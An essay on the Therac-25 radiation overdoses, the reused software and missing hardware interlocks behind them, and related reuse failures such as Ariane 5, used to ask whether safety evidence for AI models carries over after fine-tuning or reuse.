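# The Therac-25's inherited software and whether safety evidence carries over when AI models are reused or retrained

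## The Therac machines and the six overdoses

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. It went on sale in late 1982, and hospitals and clinics in the United States and Canada installed eleven machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave six cancer patients massive overdoses. Three died from the overdose or its complications, and the other three suffered severe radiation injuries. Faults in the software contributed to the overdoses, and AECL had adapted some of that software from earlier machines in the line.

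The standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which draws on lawsuits, regulators' files and correspondence. Leveson and Turner could learn little about how AECL wrote and tested the program. *Medical Devices* (Leveson, 1995), a later retelling, adds that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so parts of the story rely on what AECL said and a few are still guesses.

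### Three machines

A medical linear accelerator drives electrons to high energy and aims them at a tumour. Electrons treat shallow tissue well but do not reach far, so the machine converts the beam into X-rays for deeper tumours. Engineers measure the beam's energy in millions of electron volts (MeV).

In the early 1970s AECL and the French company CGR began to build such machines together. They first built the Therac-6, a 6 MeV machine that produced only X-rays, and then the Therac-20, a 20 MeV machine that produced both X-rays and electrons. Both were based on older CGR accelerators, the Neptune and the Sagittaire, which had histories of clinical use and no computer in them. The partners added a minicomputer to each to make it more convenient to operate. The machines could have run without the computer, and the partners kept the usual safety hardware, including the interlocks.

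An interlock is a device that physically prevents a machine from acting unless a safety condition is met, whatever the software commands. For example, a switch in a microwave oven's door keeps the oven from heating while the door is open. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks, as well as separate protective circuits that monitored the electron beam and kept it off if something was wrong.

AECL designed the Therac-25 without CGR. In the mid-1970s, its engineers had found a way to fold the long path along which an accelerator speeds up electrons, which made the machine smaller and cheaper to produce. The Therac-25 could deliver X-rays at 25 MeV or electrons at 5 to 25 MeV. AECL planned for computer control from the outset instead of building around an older stand-alone machine as before. It had the computer set up and monitor the hardware, and chose not to duplicate all of the existing interlocks.

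The Therac-25 had some hardware protection, such as a system that cut the power when a piece of hardware malfunctioned. But Leveson and Turner found that software checks had replaced many traditional interlocks, and safety depended far more on the program than it had on the older machines. They add that other companies were making the same change at the time, some because they thought hardware backups were not worth the expense and some because they trusted software more than hardware.

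### Why the turntable mattered

A machine that delivers two kinds of treatment from one beam has to swap the equipment between the beam and the patient. On the Therac-25, that equipment sat on a rotating turntable with three working positions.

For electron treatment, the turntable moved scanning magnets into place to spread the narrow beam to a safe concentration. For X-ray treatment, it moved in a target, which gives off X-rays when electrons strike it, and a "beam flattener", a cone-shaped filter that evens out the X-rays across the treatment area. Each of these two positions had its own ion chamber to measure the dose. The third position, for the "field light", was only for aiming, and used a mirror and a lamp to show the operator where the beam would fall. It had no ion chamber because the beam was not supposed to come on there.

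The flattener absorbs so much radiation that X-ray mode needs an electron current some 100 times greater than electron mode. If the target and flattener are not in place, the patient can receive a raw, concentrated electron beam at that current. Leveson and Turner call this the basic hazard of dual-mode machines.

Manufacturers had traditionally used electromechanical interlocks to make sure the turntable and its equipment were in the correct position before treatment started. On the Therac-25, three small switches signaled the turntable's position to the computer, and the program determined whether the beam could come on. If the program got this wrong, or set the beam for one mode and the turntable for another, no independent check would catch the mistake.

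### The six accidents

Therac-25s had been treating patients since 1983, apparently without incident, before the first known overdose. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (the rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). A whole-body dose of 500 rads kills about half of the people who receive it. The patients in the table received their doses over small areas of the body, where the harm depends on which tissue the beam hits.

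| Place | Date | Estimated dose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennestone Regional Oncology Center, Marietta, Georgia | 3 June 1985 | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 rads | Lost her breast and the use of her shoulder and arm; constant pain |
| Ontario Cancer Foundation clinic, Hamilton, Ontario | 26 July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 rads | Died of her cancer in November 1985; would otherwise have needed a hip replacement |
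| Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital, Washington | December 1985 | No figure; staff thought it much lower than in the 1987 accident | Chronic ulcer and dead tissue, which surgeons repaired; survived with minor disability |
| East Texas Cancer Center, Tyler, Texas | 21 March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 rads | Paralysis; died of complications five months later |
| East Texas Cancer Center, Tyler, Texas | 11 April 1986 | About 25,000 rads | Brain injury; died on 1 May 1986 |
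| Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital, Washington | 17 January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 rads | Already terminally ill; died in April 1987 of complications related to the overdose |

These figures are rough. When clinics later re-created the faults, the dose varied enormously, because the software set very different starting pulse rates on different machines and the beam took about 0.3 seconds to shut off. The April 1986 figure comes from a measurement AECL made later on its own equipment. Fritz Hager, the Tyler hospital's physicist, also took measurements, but could determine only that the dose was above 4,000 rads.

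The March 1986 accident at Tyler is the best documented of the early ones. The operator had typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common slip, and went back up the screen to correct it. The display showed that the beam was ready. She turned it on, and after a moment the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and a reading of 6 units delivered out of the 202 she had requested. This looked like an underdose, so she pressed the "P" key to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back, and he was getting up to fetch help when the second burst hit him. The operator could not see or hear this because the video monitor was unplugged that day and the audio monitor was broken.

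The display showed an underdose when the patient had received a hundred times too much. The beam was so dense that it saturated the ion chambers, and a saturated chamber gives a low reading. An AECL technician later testified that the message meant a dose either too high or too low, and Leveson added in *Medical Devices* that AECL had expected to use such messages only in its own development work.

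Pressing "P" was also routine for operators. The machine could stop in two ways. A "suspend" forced a complete reset, while a milder "pause" let the operator continue with one keystroke, up to five times in a row. Pauses were common, and a therapist at one clinic reported that on some days there were about 40 dose-rate malfunctions alone. At Hamilton, the display showed "no dose" after each attempt, and the operator continued until the machine stopped accepting the command.

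AECL was slow to believe that its machine could overdose patients. When the Kennestone physicist asked whether the beam could come on without being spread, AECL's engineers called back three days later and said it could not. In February 1986 AECL wrote to Yakima that no malfunction of the Therac-25 could have produced the patient's injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases, although AECL had investigated the Hamilton overdose the summer before. The hospitals mostly learned of one another's accidents through personal contacts.

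After the Hamilton accident, AECL missed a chance to prevent later overdoses. It could not reproduce the accident, suspected one of the turntable's position switches, and changed the switches and some of the software. In September 1985 the clinic's consultant concluded that something other than the computer should verify the turntable's position, and in November the Canadian radiation regulator asked AECL for an independent interlock. Four more overdoses followed before AECL agreed to install one. It is unclear whether the interlock would have prevented all four, because the Tyler accidents arose from a different software fault than the 1987 accident at Yakima.

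### The recall and the new interlocks

After Hager and the operator at Tyler reproduced Malfunction 54, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986 and demanded a corrective action plan. AECL's first version, in June, had six items. Most changed the software or the manuals, but one added a circuit board that would shut down the beam without relying on the software. The FDA found that the plan lacked detail and repeatedly sent it back.

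Meanwhile the machines stayed in use, and some clinics added their own hardware. The Vancouver clinic had fitted an interlock that checked the current from the electron gun. AECL called it redundant, but the other users disagreed. AECL had still not installed its own changes when the second Yakima patient received his overdose in January 1987. One of AECL's quality assurance managers told the FDA that those changes would have prevented the overdose.

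After that accident, the FDA took a stricter position. On 10 February 1987 it asked AECL to tell customers to stop using the Therac-25 for routine therapy, and Canadian authorities gave similar instructions. The advice stood until August. The FDA also insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable. By then its officials doubted that anyone could find every fault in the program. In an internal memorandum that Leveson and Turner quote, one director wrote, "I am not convinced that there are not other software glitches," referring to glitches that could seriously injure someone.

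The FDA put the recall in Class I, its most serious category. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (1989), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, lists it under 3 June 1987. The entry records five accelerators (the American ones), two software defects and a patient's death. Only 48 of the 1,635 device recalls in fiscal years 1983 to 1988 were in Class I.

AECL issued the fifth and final version of the plan on 21 July 1987. It corrected the known software faults, replaced the cryptic messages with meaningful ones, and turned every dose-related pause into a full suspend, so that operators could no longer restart with one key. There were 23 further software changes. But the plan also put back protection that did not depend on the program:

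- A hardware circuit would halt the beam after a single pulse of dangerous strength. The original software had waited for three high readings in a row.
- A sensor on the turntable, separate from the switches, would show operators its exact position.
- An interlock with the magnet that bends the beam would ensure that the target and flattener were in place in X-ray mode.

The plan also barred the beam from coming on while the turntable was in the field-light position or between positions, which directly addressed the 1987 Yakima accident. The single-pulse circuit is more general because it reacts to the beam itself, so it would work just as well against an undiscovered software fault.

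AECL recommended still more hardware in a safety analysis it completed in 1988. An outside consultant had inspected the code that controlled electron-beam spreading and energy selection, and had found no execution path that would fail. But the code was so complex, and the time to inspect it so short, that this gave little confidence, so AECL decided to add interlocks independent of the computer for both functions. The Therac-25 thus ended up with much of the kind of hardware protection that the Therac-20 had always had.

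### A good record in a changed system

At least one of the faults behind the overdoses was also present in the Therac-20, where it blew fuses but hurt nobody because the protective circuits kept the beam off. Looking back after thirty years, Leveson (2017) concludes in *The Therac-25* that safety is a quality of the system that uses the software, not of the software by itself. If she is right, years of harmless service reflect both a component and its surroundings, and it is hard to tell from the record alone how much each contributed.

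Safety evidence is the tests, analyses and operating history that engineers use to support a claim that a system is safe. When they reuse a component with a good safety record in a changed system, it would be odd to disregard the whole record, since a program that has run for years has at least shown that it mostly works. But after the Therac-25, it is hard to defend relying on all of it.

The same question now comes up for artificial intelligence. An AI model is a computer system that uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The weights come from training on data, not from anyone writing them by hand, and they determine how the model behaves. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data, which changes the weights and can change the behaviour. A safeguard is a protection outside the weights,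 such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests or a person who reviews the model's output before anyone acts on it.

Suppose a developer tests a model and finds it acceptably safe. Later, a customer fine-tunes it, uses it for a purpose the testers didn't consider, or runs it without the filter, or the developer replaces it with a newer model of the same family. Do the old test results carry over, meaning they still support the same conclusion about safety?

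## Which code was inherited, and which accidents it explains

The 1993 investigation, which Leveson co-wrote, gives a more complicated history of the Therac-25's software than many retellings do, and the details affect how many of the accidents one can blame on inherited code. In those retellings, AECL moved the Therac-20's program onto a machine that lacked the Therac-20's interlocks. Even Leveson wrote in 2017 that much of the Therac-25's software had run on the Therac-20.

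### Where the program came from

Work on the Therac-6 software began in 1972, and CGR wrote the first version. For the Therac-20, CGR's employees extended the program to handle electrons as well as X-rays. AECL started the Therac-25's program from the Therac-6 package, and told the FDA that it had carried over the program's structure and certain subroutines around 1976. Because the Therac-6 package had no routines for electron treatment, AECL borrowed those from the Therac-20. Its agreements with CGR let either company use the technology of their joint products elsewhere.

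AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 reused routines from the Therac-20. In a letter to a Therac-25 user, he wrote that the company had developed the two programs independently from a common base, the Therac-6 package. According to Leveson and Turner, the reuse was discovered only after one of the Therac-25's faults turned up in the Therac-20. Until then, he could hardly have asked what the routines had relied on in the older machine.

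Other parts were new, including the core of the program, which decides what runs when. AECL wrote it specifically for the Therac-25. A single programmer developed the machine's software over several years in assembly language, which spells out a computer's operations one by one.

Nobody outside AECL seems to know how much of the finished program came from each source. AECL treated the design as proprietary and refused to show users the source code. The programmer left in 1986. None of the AECL employees who testified in one of the lawsuits could describe the programmer's education or experience. The parties settled that lawsuit before the lawyers could question the programmer. Much of the material that Leveson and Turner used is not public, so other researchers cannot easily check their account.

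### The eight seconds at Tyler

Both Tyler overdoses came from a fault in how the program handled changes to a prescription. Hager, the hospital's physicist, retraced the operator's steps with her and found that fast editing triggered the fault. He had to practise before he could edit fast enough to produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to edit faster.

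Speed mattered because the program ran several tasks concurrently. The tasks communicated through shared variables, memory that more than one task can read or change, and nothing else synchronized them. This can cause race conditions, faults in which the result depends on which task gets to a variable first.

One shared variable recorded whether the operator had finished entering the prescription. Another held the chosen mode and energy in two parts: one part determined where the turntable went, and the other determined which beam settings the program loaded. From AECL's own description to the FDA, Leveson and Turner reconstruct what happened:

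1. The operator typed "x" for X-ray and moved down to the command line at the bottom of the screen. The program marked the entry as complete.
2. The data-entry routine loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the magnets that bend the beam. This took about 8 seconds.
3. The program set the magnets one after another, with a delay for each. It looked for edits only while a certain flag was on, and it switched that flag off at the end of the first delay. For the rest of the 8 seconds it missed any edit.
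4. In that time the operator moved back up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line. The screen showed electron mode, and a separate task turned the turntable to the electron position.
5. Once the magnets were set, the data-entry routine found the entry marked as complete and passed control to the next stage. It did not run again, so the beam kept its X-ray settings.

The beam therefore came on at the X-ray current with no target or flattener in its path. The program apparently did not check the turntable's position against the beam settings.

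AECL had to make two changes to the program. One kept the flag on until all the magnets were set. The other added a variable to show whether the cursor had left the command line, because the original variable showed only that the cursor had been there at some point. Meanwhile, in a letter of 15 April 1986, AECL told users to take the cap off the "cursor up" key and tape its contacts open. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger.

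An earlier change had made it easy to finish an edit within 8 seconds. Operators had complained that entering a treatment took too long, so AECL changed the software before installing the first machine, letting them copy values by pressing the return key. They could correct one letter and then move quickly down the screen by pressing return repeatedly. Even so, the Tyler clinic treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident.

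### Blown fuses in Chicago

Therac-20 users heard about the Tyler accidents informally from Therac-25 users, and some wondered whether their own machines had the same problem. One of them was Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago's Joint Center for Radiation Therapy. He tried to reproduce the error on the center's Therac-20 and failed.

Two months later, Borger found that the center's Therac-20 had the same fault as the Therac-25. The center taught radiation therapy students on the Therac-20, and ever since the center got it, the machine had blown fuses and tripped circuit breakers whenever a new class started. This could happen three times a week and then stop for months. Borger noticed that new students made all kinds of mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. He tried different sequences of edits, found that some coincided with blown fuses, and traced these to the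 fault. He told the FDA, which notified Therac-20 users before the end of 1986.

On the Therac-20 this fault was masked, meaning that it did no harm because the protective circuits blocked its effect. An experienced operator who typed fast set it off at Tyler, while in Chicago it was beginners who did not yet know the usual way to edit.

How the fault got into both programs can only be inferred. It most likely came with the borrowed electron-mode routines, because a program that only produced X-rays would have had no change of mode to miss. In that case, CGR's employees probably wrote the faulty code and AECL took it over. But some of the trouble lay in how the tasks shared information. That could date back to the Therac-6, in which case AECL would still have inherited the fault.

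### The counter at Yakima

The overdose at Yakima in January 1987 had a different cause. The operator turned the turntable to the field-light position to check the patient's alignment, then gave the "set" command, which should have moved it into place for X-rays. The beam came on with the turntable still in the field-light position.

AECL's engineers could not reproduce the overdose, and the machine appeared to work perfectly in all their tests. The best clue was a sheet of film that the operator had forgotten to remove from under the patient. When the hospital's physicist exposed another sheet with the turntable in the field-light position, the two appeared to match. After a week of checking hardware, AECL examined the program and found a flaw that could explain the overdose.

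While the machine was getting ready, a set-up routine ran repeatedly until everything was in place. The program checked the turntable if a shared variable called Class3 was nonzero. If Class3 was zero, the program assumed everything was consistent and skipped the check.

The set-up routine kept Class3 above zero by adding one on every pass. But Class3 was a single byte, which can hold only 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it went back to zero and the program skipped the check. At Yakima the operator gave the "set" command at that moment, and the program turned on the full 25 MeV beam with no target and no scanning. The patient should have received 86 rads in all but received thousands.

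The set-up routine ran several hundred times before a treatment, so the Class3 counter must have returned to zero during many set-ups. This did no harm unless the turntable was out of position and the command came at the wrong instant. AECL repaired this by making the routine give Class3 a fixed value instead of adding to it.

Leveson and Turner do not report this fault in either of the older machines. The Therac-25 programmer may have introduced it, or it may have come with the structure that AECL took from the Therac-6. There is no way to tell without the code, so it would be wrong to count the fault as either inherited or new.

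### The three other accidents

Leveson and Turner conclude that nobody can determine which software errors were involved in the 1985 overdoses at Kennestone, Hamilton and Yakima. They think race conditions or still unknown errors could have been responsible.

The Hamilton accident is the least obscure. AECL suspected the turntable switch, but its tests of the switch were inconclusive. The machine's behaviour and the patient's injuries resembled those at Yakima in 1987. In January of that year, Ed Miller of the FDA noted that the same thing had probably happened in Hamilton. *Expectation of code reuse in developing new software* (Chan, 2001), a student essay from MIT, names the counter as the direct cause at Hamilton, but the evidence shows only that it was probably the cause.

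Two Yakima patients, a year apart, had burns in parallel stripes, which suggests that similar events caused them. The second patient's burn matched the slots in a tray that holds shielding blocks. By the time the staff recognised the first patient's burn as abnormal, they had thrown away the trays used in that treatment and could not re-create the arrangement.

The Kennestone accident looks more like those at Tyler, if it looks like either. The patient was due to receive electrons, and in early 1985 AECL had found a "cursor up" problem in the machine's service mode at Kennestone and one other clinic. AECL found the problem again that summer, and both times believed it had fixed it. It is unknown whether this problem was related to the Tyler accidents. Kennestone's machine was not printing treatment records at the time of the overdose, so no paper record of the settings exists.

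A fault shared with the Therac-20 is therefore established for two of the six accidents. Kennestone might be a third.

### Would the accidents have happened anyway?

Short accounts often attribute the accidents to one programming error. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), which argues for proving programs correct mathematically, gives a race condition during rapid entry as the root cause of all the incidents, and says at least six patients died, when the number was three. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) includes a formal model of the Therac-25 that fails when the operator reselects the mode, and equates this failure with the race condition behind the real accidents. The race condition fits the accidents at Tyler, but even without it, the fault in the counter would have injured the patient at Yakima and probably the one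 at Hamilton.

Leveson and Turner reject any single cause. They put little weight on the particular coding errors and more on the basic mistakes of poor software engineering and building a machine that relied on software for its safety. They also criticise AECL's handling of reports and its unrealistic estimates of risk. All of these can have contributed, but they do not matter equally. One way to compare them is to ask which overdoses would still have happened without each one.

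Huff and Brown (2021), in *Integrating Ethics into a Computing Curriculum*, attribute the overdoses to poor software design, and plenty of evidence supports them. AECL kept little documentation and had no single test plan for the software. Its quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the program for 2,700 hours, then explained under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. AECL did only a "small amount" of the software testing on a simulator and most of it on the complete machine.

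Better testing might not have been enough, though. Chan thinks that rigorous tests would almost certainly have exposed the data-entry fault. *Medical Devices* argues instead that standard tests would most likely have missed the known errors because the design was so complicated. Miller also doubted that testing could find every fault that depends on an operator acting at a precise moment. What happened after the first overdose at Tyler supports their doubts, because two AECL engineers spent a day trying to reproduce a malfunction they knew had occurred and could not.

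Comparing the turntable's position with the beam settings should have caught the Tyler error, and using a fixed value instead of a counter would have removed the known Yakima error. It is less clear how much to blame the programmer. Huff and Brown argue that programmers in the 1970s understood race conditions poorly and that it is anachronistic to fault AECL's programmer for not using the right techniques, though they still hold the company responsible for many other safety errors. Good engineering would have made overdoses less likely but would not have ruled them out, since nobody knows how many other dangerous faults the program contained.

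**Ignored reports.** Better follow-up had the best chance of helping later patients, but it could not have saved the first, because there was nothing yet to follow up. Leveson and Turner say that the Kennestone physicist's first call should have led to an extensive investigation, and that the lawsuit the patient filed in November 1985 should have had an immediate response. AECL told the FDA that it learned of the incident only when it received the suit in March 1986, but the Tyler physicist, citing his colleague at Kennestone, reported that AECL had official notice in November.

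US law required manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries, but did not require hospitals to do so until 1990.

AECL investigated the Hamilton accident but reached a doubtful conclusion. It then announced that its new switch arrangement had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. The Yakima physicist later wrote that this claim was one reason the staff did not believe their first patient had received an overdose. The investigation may have been worse than none because it created false confidence.

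The clearest missed opportunity came after the first Tyler accident. The hospital's physicist recalled asking AECL about other overexposures and being told there were none. The clinic put the machine back into service on 7 April 1986, and the second patient received his fatal dose four days later. If AECL had told the clinic about the Hamilton overexposure, the clinic might well have kept the machine off.

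If AECL had written its own electron routines, the Tyler fault might never have entered the Therac-25. But the same programmer would presumably have written them in the same way, with no guarantee of fewer faults. Chan defends reuse on these grounds, arguing that borrowed and new code are both likely to contain errors and both need testing. Her example of dangerous new code is the Yakima counter, but its origin is unknown, which weakens this part of her argument.

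Reuse could also have done harm by making AECL overconfident. According to *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* (2016), people assumed the Therac-20's software had no faults because the machine had run without failures. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it, and the quality assurance manager can't have been relying on the history of routines he didn't know had been reused.

The closest thing to documentary evidence that AECL counted the earlier machines' record in favour of the Therac-25 is a safety analysis it carried out in March 1983. AECL excluded any remaining software errors from the analysis on the ground that extensive testing had reduced them, both on a simulator and "under field conditions on teletherapy units" (machines that treat patients with a beam from outside the body). The Therac-25 had only just gone on sale, so some of those units may well have been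 older models, but the wording does not settle whether they were.

**Missing interlocks.** *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) argues that the Therac-20's fuses would have prevented many of the accidents. For the Tyler accidents, this is about as well supported as a counterfactual can be, because the same fault occurred in Chicago on a Therac-20, which still had its protective circuits, and it blew fuses and injured nobody. A formal comparison of the Therac-20 and Therac-25 designs in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) also favours the Therac-20.

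At Yakima in 1987, a traditional hardware interlock on the turntable should have kept the beam off regardless of what the counter did. An interlock would probably have done the same in the three 1985 accidents, if each involved a beam that was neither spread nor filtered. This holds whichever fault was responsible, so the missing hardware is the best candidate to explain all six overdoses.

The Tyler accidents required both a fault in the reused software and the absence of hardware interlocks. AECL took over a routine from the Therac-20 but left out the circuits that had kept its fault harmless. Those circuits would not have corrected the software, but with them the Tyler clinic would probably have had only some unexplained blown fuses.

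## What a safety assumption is

A safety assumption is a condition on users, surroundings or other components that must hold for a system to be safe. The electron-mode routines that AECL borrowed from the Therac-20 depended on one. Engineers who prove things about software have a notation for such conditions, which helps identify what changes when someone moves a component into a new system.

### Systems and environments

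Engineers write C‖E ⊨ P to mean that a system C, running together with its environment E, satisfies a safety property P. The environment is everything outside the system that affects it, such as an operator or a power supply. A safety property is a requirement that some particular bad thing never happens.

A proof that C‖E ⊨ P applies to C and E as a pair. If the environment changes from E to E′, that proof does not establish C‖E′ ⊨ P, even if the code of C is unchanged.

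Whether something belongs to the environment depends on what one is reusing. If C is the whole Therac-20, the protective circuits are part of C, but if C is only the electron routines, the circuits belong to E, along with the operator and the rest of the machine. AECL moved the routines into an environment that lacked the circuits.

E is usually stricter than safety requires. A machine that is safe with an operator who never mistypes may also be safe with one who mistypes all day. In *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, Rômulo Meira-Góes and colleagues define exactly how far the environment can depart from E before P fails. They describe C, E and P as finite state machines, each of which is a list of states and the permitted moves between them. A deviation d is a set of extra moves. Adding these moves to E gives a new environment, E_d, and C is robust to d if C‖E_d ⊨ P. Only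 extra moves matter, because removing moves from E cannot make a safe system unsafe.

The robustness of C, written Δ, is the set of the largest deviations from E under which P still holds. There can be several, because two deviations may each be safe alone but not together. A twin-engine airliner, for example, can fly if either engine fails, but not if both do. On this account, P holds as long as the real environment stays within at least one of the deviations in Δ, even if it doesn't match E.

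This also lets us compare two designs that have the same E and P. One is at least as robust as the other if it tolerates every deviation the other tolerates, and strictly more robust if it also tolerates some the other does not.

### The Therac-20 and Therac-25 compared

Meira-Góes and colleagues modeled each Therac as three small state machines for the terminal, the beam and the turntable. The environment is a nurse who follows the normal routine. The nurse types "x" for X-rays or "e" for electrons, presses "enter", waits for the message "beam ready" and presses "b" to fire. The safety property requires the flattener to be in place whenever the machine has just fired an X-ray beam.

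The two models differ in the beam. The Therac-20's beam has a state for switching modes that the Therac-25's lacks. It leaves this state for X-ray mode only after the flattener has rotated into position. This represents the hardware interlocks.

Both models pass ordinary verification, in which a program explores every state that the system can reach with the normal nurse. That nurse never changes a mode after choosing it, so the interlocks are never needed. Both machines also tolerate a nurse who keeps pressing "enter" or the "up" key after choosing a mode.

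The two machines differ when the nurse types "e", perhaps presses "enter", moves back up and types "x". If the nurse then presses "enter" and fires before the flattener is in place, the Therac-25 delivers an unflattened X-ray beam, while the Therac-20 waits for the flattener. No deviation that is safe for the Therac-25 allows this sequence. The Therac-20 tolerates it, as well as everything the Therac-25 tolerates, so the Therac-25 is strictly less robust.

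The researchers then repaired the Therac-25 model without adding hardware. They changed the terminal to ignore all keystrokes from when it displays "beam ready" until the turntable is in place. This made the repaired design exactly as robust as the Therac-20.

| Design | What makes the beam wait for the flattener | Safe with the normal nurse? | Safe if the nurse changes "e" to "x"? | Extra moves in the largest safe deviation |
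|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-20 | Hardware interlock | Yes | Yes | 26 |
| Therac-25 | Nothing | Yes | No | 21 |
| Therac-25 with new terminal | Software | Yes | Yes | 26 |

The two designs in the last row are equal only with respect to what the nurse might do, so the row doesn't show that AECL could have done without interlocks. The model assumes that the terminal works as designed, which means the repair replaces an assumption about the operator with one about the software. A physical interlock would still hold the beam back if the program had another fault, such as the one in the counter at Yakima.

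The model also simplifies the real machines in other ways. Its turntable has only two positions, neither of which is the field-light position, so it can't represent the Yakima overdose of 1987. In the comparison, the nurse can fire the beam only once. The nurse changes from electrons to X-rays, whereas the operator at Tyler changed from X-rays to electrons and the beam kept its X-ray settings. Both sequences leave an X-ray beam without a flattener, so the model reproduces the type of error that occurred at Tyler but not the exact error.

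Checking every possible deviation is also difficult in practice. The number of deviations grows exponentially, and most of them could never happen. In *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, a small manufacturing cell with one machine and a one-part buffer has 2^101 possible deviations. The paper proposes having a language model list the physically feasible moves and checking only those.

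For the Therac-25, GPT-5.2 listed nine moves and Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed 21. The researchers judged that six of GPT-5.2's moves and eight of Claude's were feasible. Only five feasible moves were on both lists, so each model missed at least one that the other found. A proof that covers only the listed departures does not show that the system is safe under an unlisted one.

### Three kinds of assumption

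The Therac comparison concerns an assumption about users. Another case study by Meira-Góes and colleagues is a voting machine that is secure as long as voters confirm their choice before leaving the booth. If a voter forgets, a corrupt official can go in, press "back" and change the vote, as officials did in an American fraud case.

One model of a bedside pump for pain medicine relies on an assumption about the pump's surroundings. The pump must not give any medicine after a power failure, and it meets this requirement if nobody unplugs it during treatment. It has batteries, but they can run out, and the analysis found no case in which someone unexpectedly unplugged the pump and the requirement still held.

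Safety assumptions can also be about other components, as they were with SOHO, a spacecraft that observes the Sun. Its operators lost contact with it for four months in 1998. According to *Making Embedded Software Reuse Practical and Safe* (Leveson and Weiss, 2004), nobody had recorded critical assumptions about how its gyroscopes worked, and the operators violated them when they reused software from the ground control system.

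These kinds of assumptions are worth distinguishing because different events make them false. Users can depart from what the designers expected at any time, without anyone changing the system. Surroundings tend to change when someone puts the system to a new use. An assumption about another component usually fails because an engineer has replaced or removed that component, so in principle it is the easiest to check, provided the engineer knows the assumption exists.

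Whether the next engineer notices a safety assumption depends on whether anyone has recorded it where that engineer will look. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999, when it reached Mars more than 170 kilometres too low (NASA, *Lost In Translation*, 2009). Ground software had supplied thruster data in English units instead of metric ones, which the official investigation called the root cause. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* recounts the developers' fuller explanation. They had started from the software of an earlier spacecraft, whose thruster equation included the factor of 4.45 that converts pounds of force to newtons. The factor was hard to spot in the equation and had no clear comment. The new orbiter had a different thruster, so the developers changed the equation and left out the conversion without noticing.

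### Ariane 5

The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, is a well-documented case of an assumption that failed when software was reused. The rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the launch sequence began. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the failure to software from the earlier Ariane 4.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. One routine aligned this system before launch and had no use in flight. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could restart a late countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. The team did this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and didn't need this feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they did not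 want to change software that worked.

The routine calculated a quantity called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. It then converted the result from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot be larger than 32,767. The engineers had looked for conversions that might overflow and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they wanted to use no more than 80% of the computer's capacity and believed the three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

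On Ariane 4, the horizontal bias stayed within its limit. But Ariane 5 accelerated differently and built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. About 37 seconds into the sequence, the horizontal bias exceeded its limit, and the computer in the backup unit shut down. The active unit was running the same software and shut down about 0.05 seconds later. The rocket's main computer then received diagnostic data, treated it as flight data, and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

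The shutdown followed the specification, which rested on a second assumption, that failures would be random hardware faults. If one unit breaks down at random, the other will almost certainly still work. But a second unit running the same program doesn't protect against a design error, because both units contain it.

Accounts differ on how well the engineers had justified the first assumption. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, say that the analysis was correct for Ariane 4 and stopped being correct on Ariane 5. The engineers were right about Ariane 4, but perhaps partly by luck. The Lions board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and concluded that nobody had fully understood what values the horizontal bias might take after lift-off.

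Project partners at several contractual levels had agreed to leave the variables unprotected, but the reason wasn't given in the source code, and the amount of documentation hid the underlying assumption from outside reviewers. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification for the inertial reference system, so the supplier had nothing to compare the old limit with.

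For the same reason, nobody tested the unit with the new trajectory. In simulations of the whole flight control system, engineers replaced the two units with software stand-ins, partly because they considered the real ones already fully qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the original software with the actual flight data and reproduced the failure.

Ariane 5 differs from the Therac-25 in that its predecessor gave no sign that anything was wrong. Users of the Therac-20 could notice its blown fuses, but the conversion worked on every Ariane 4 flight.

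### Writing assumptions into the code

Jézéquel and Meyer blame the way Ariane's engineers specified the reused software. They argue that the limit on the horizontal bias, which was in an obscure part of a mission document, should have been in the code. Their method, design by contract, attaches conditions to each part of a program. A precondition is what must be true before the part runs, a postcondition is what the part then guarantees, and an invariant is what must stay true throughout.

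In Eiffel, a programming language that Meyer designed, the conversion routine would have started with the line "require horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias". Jézéquel and Meyer think this would probably have prevented the accident. Testers could have switched on automatic checks of the condition. More importantly, reviewers would have had a list of conditions to compare with the new rocket. Jézéquel and Meyer concede that the checks would probably not have stayed on in flight, because the computer had too little spare capacity.

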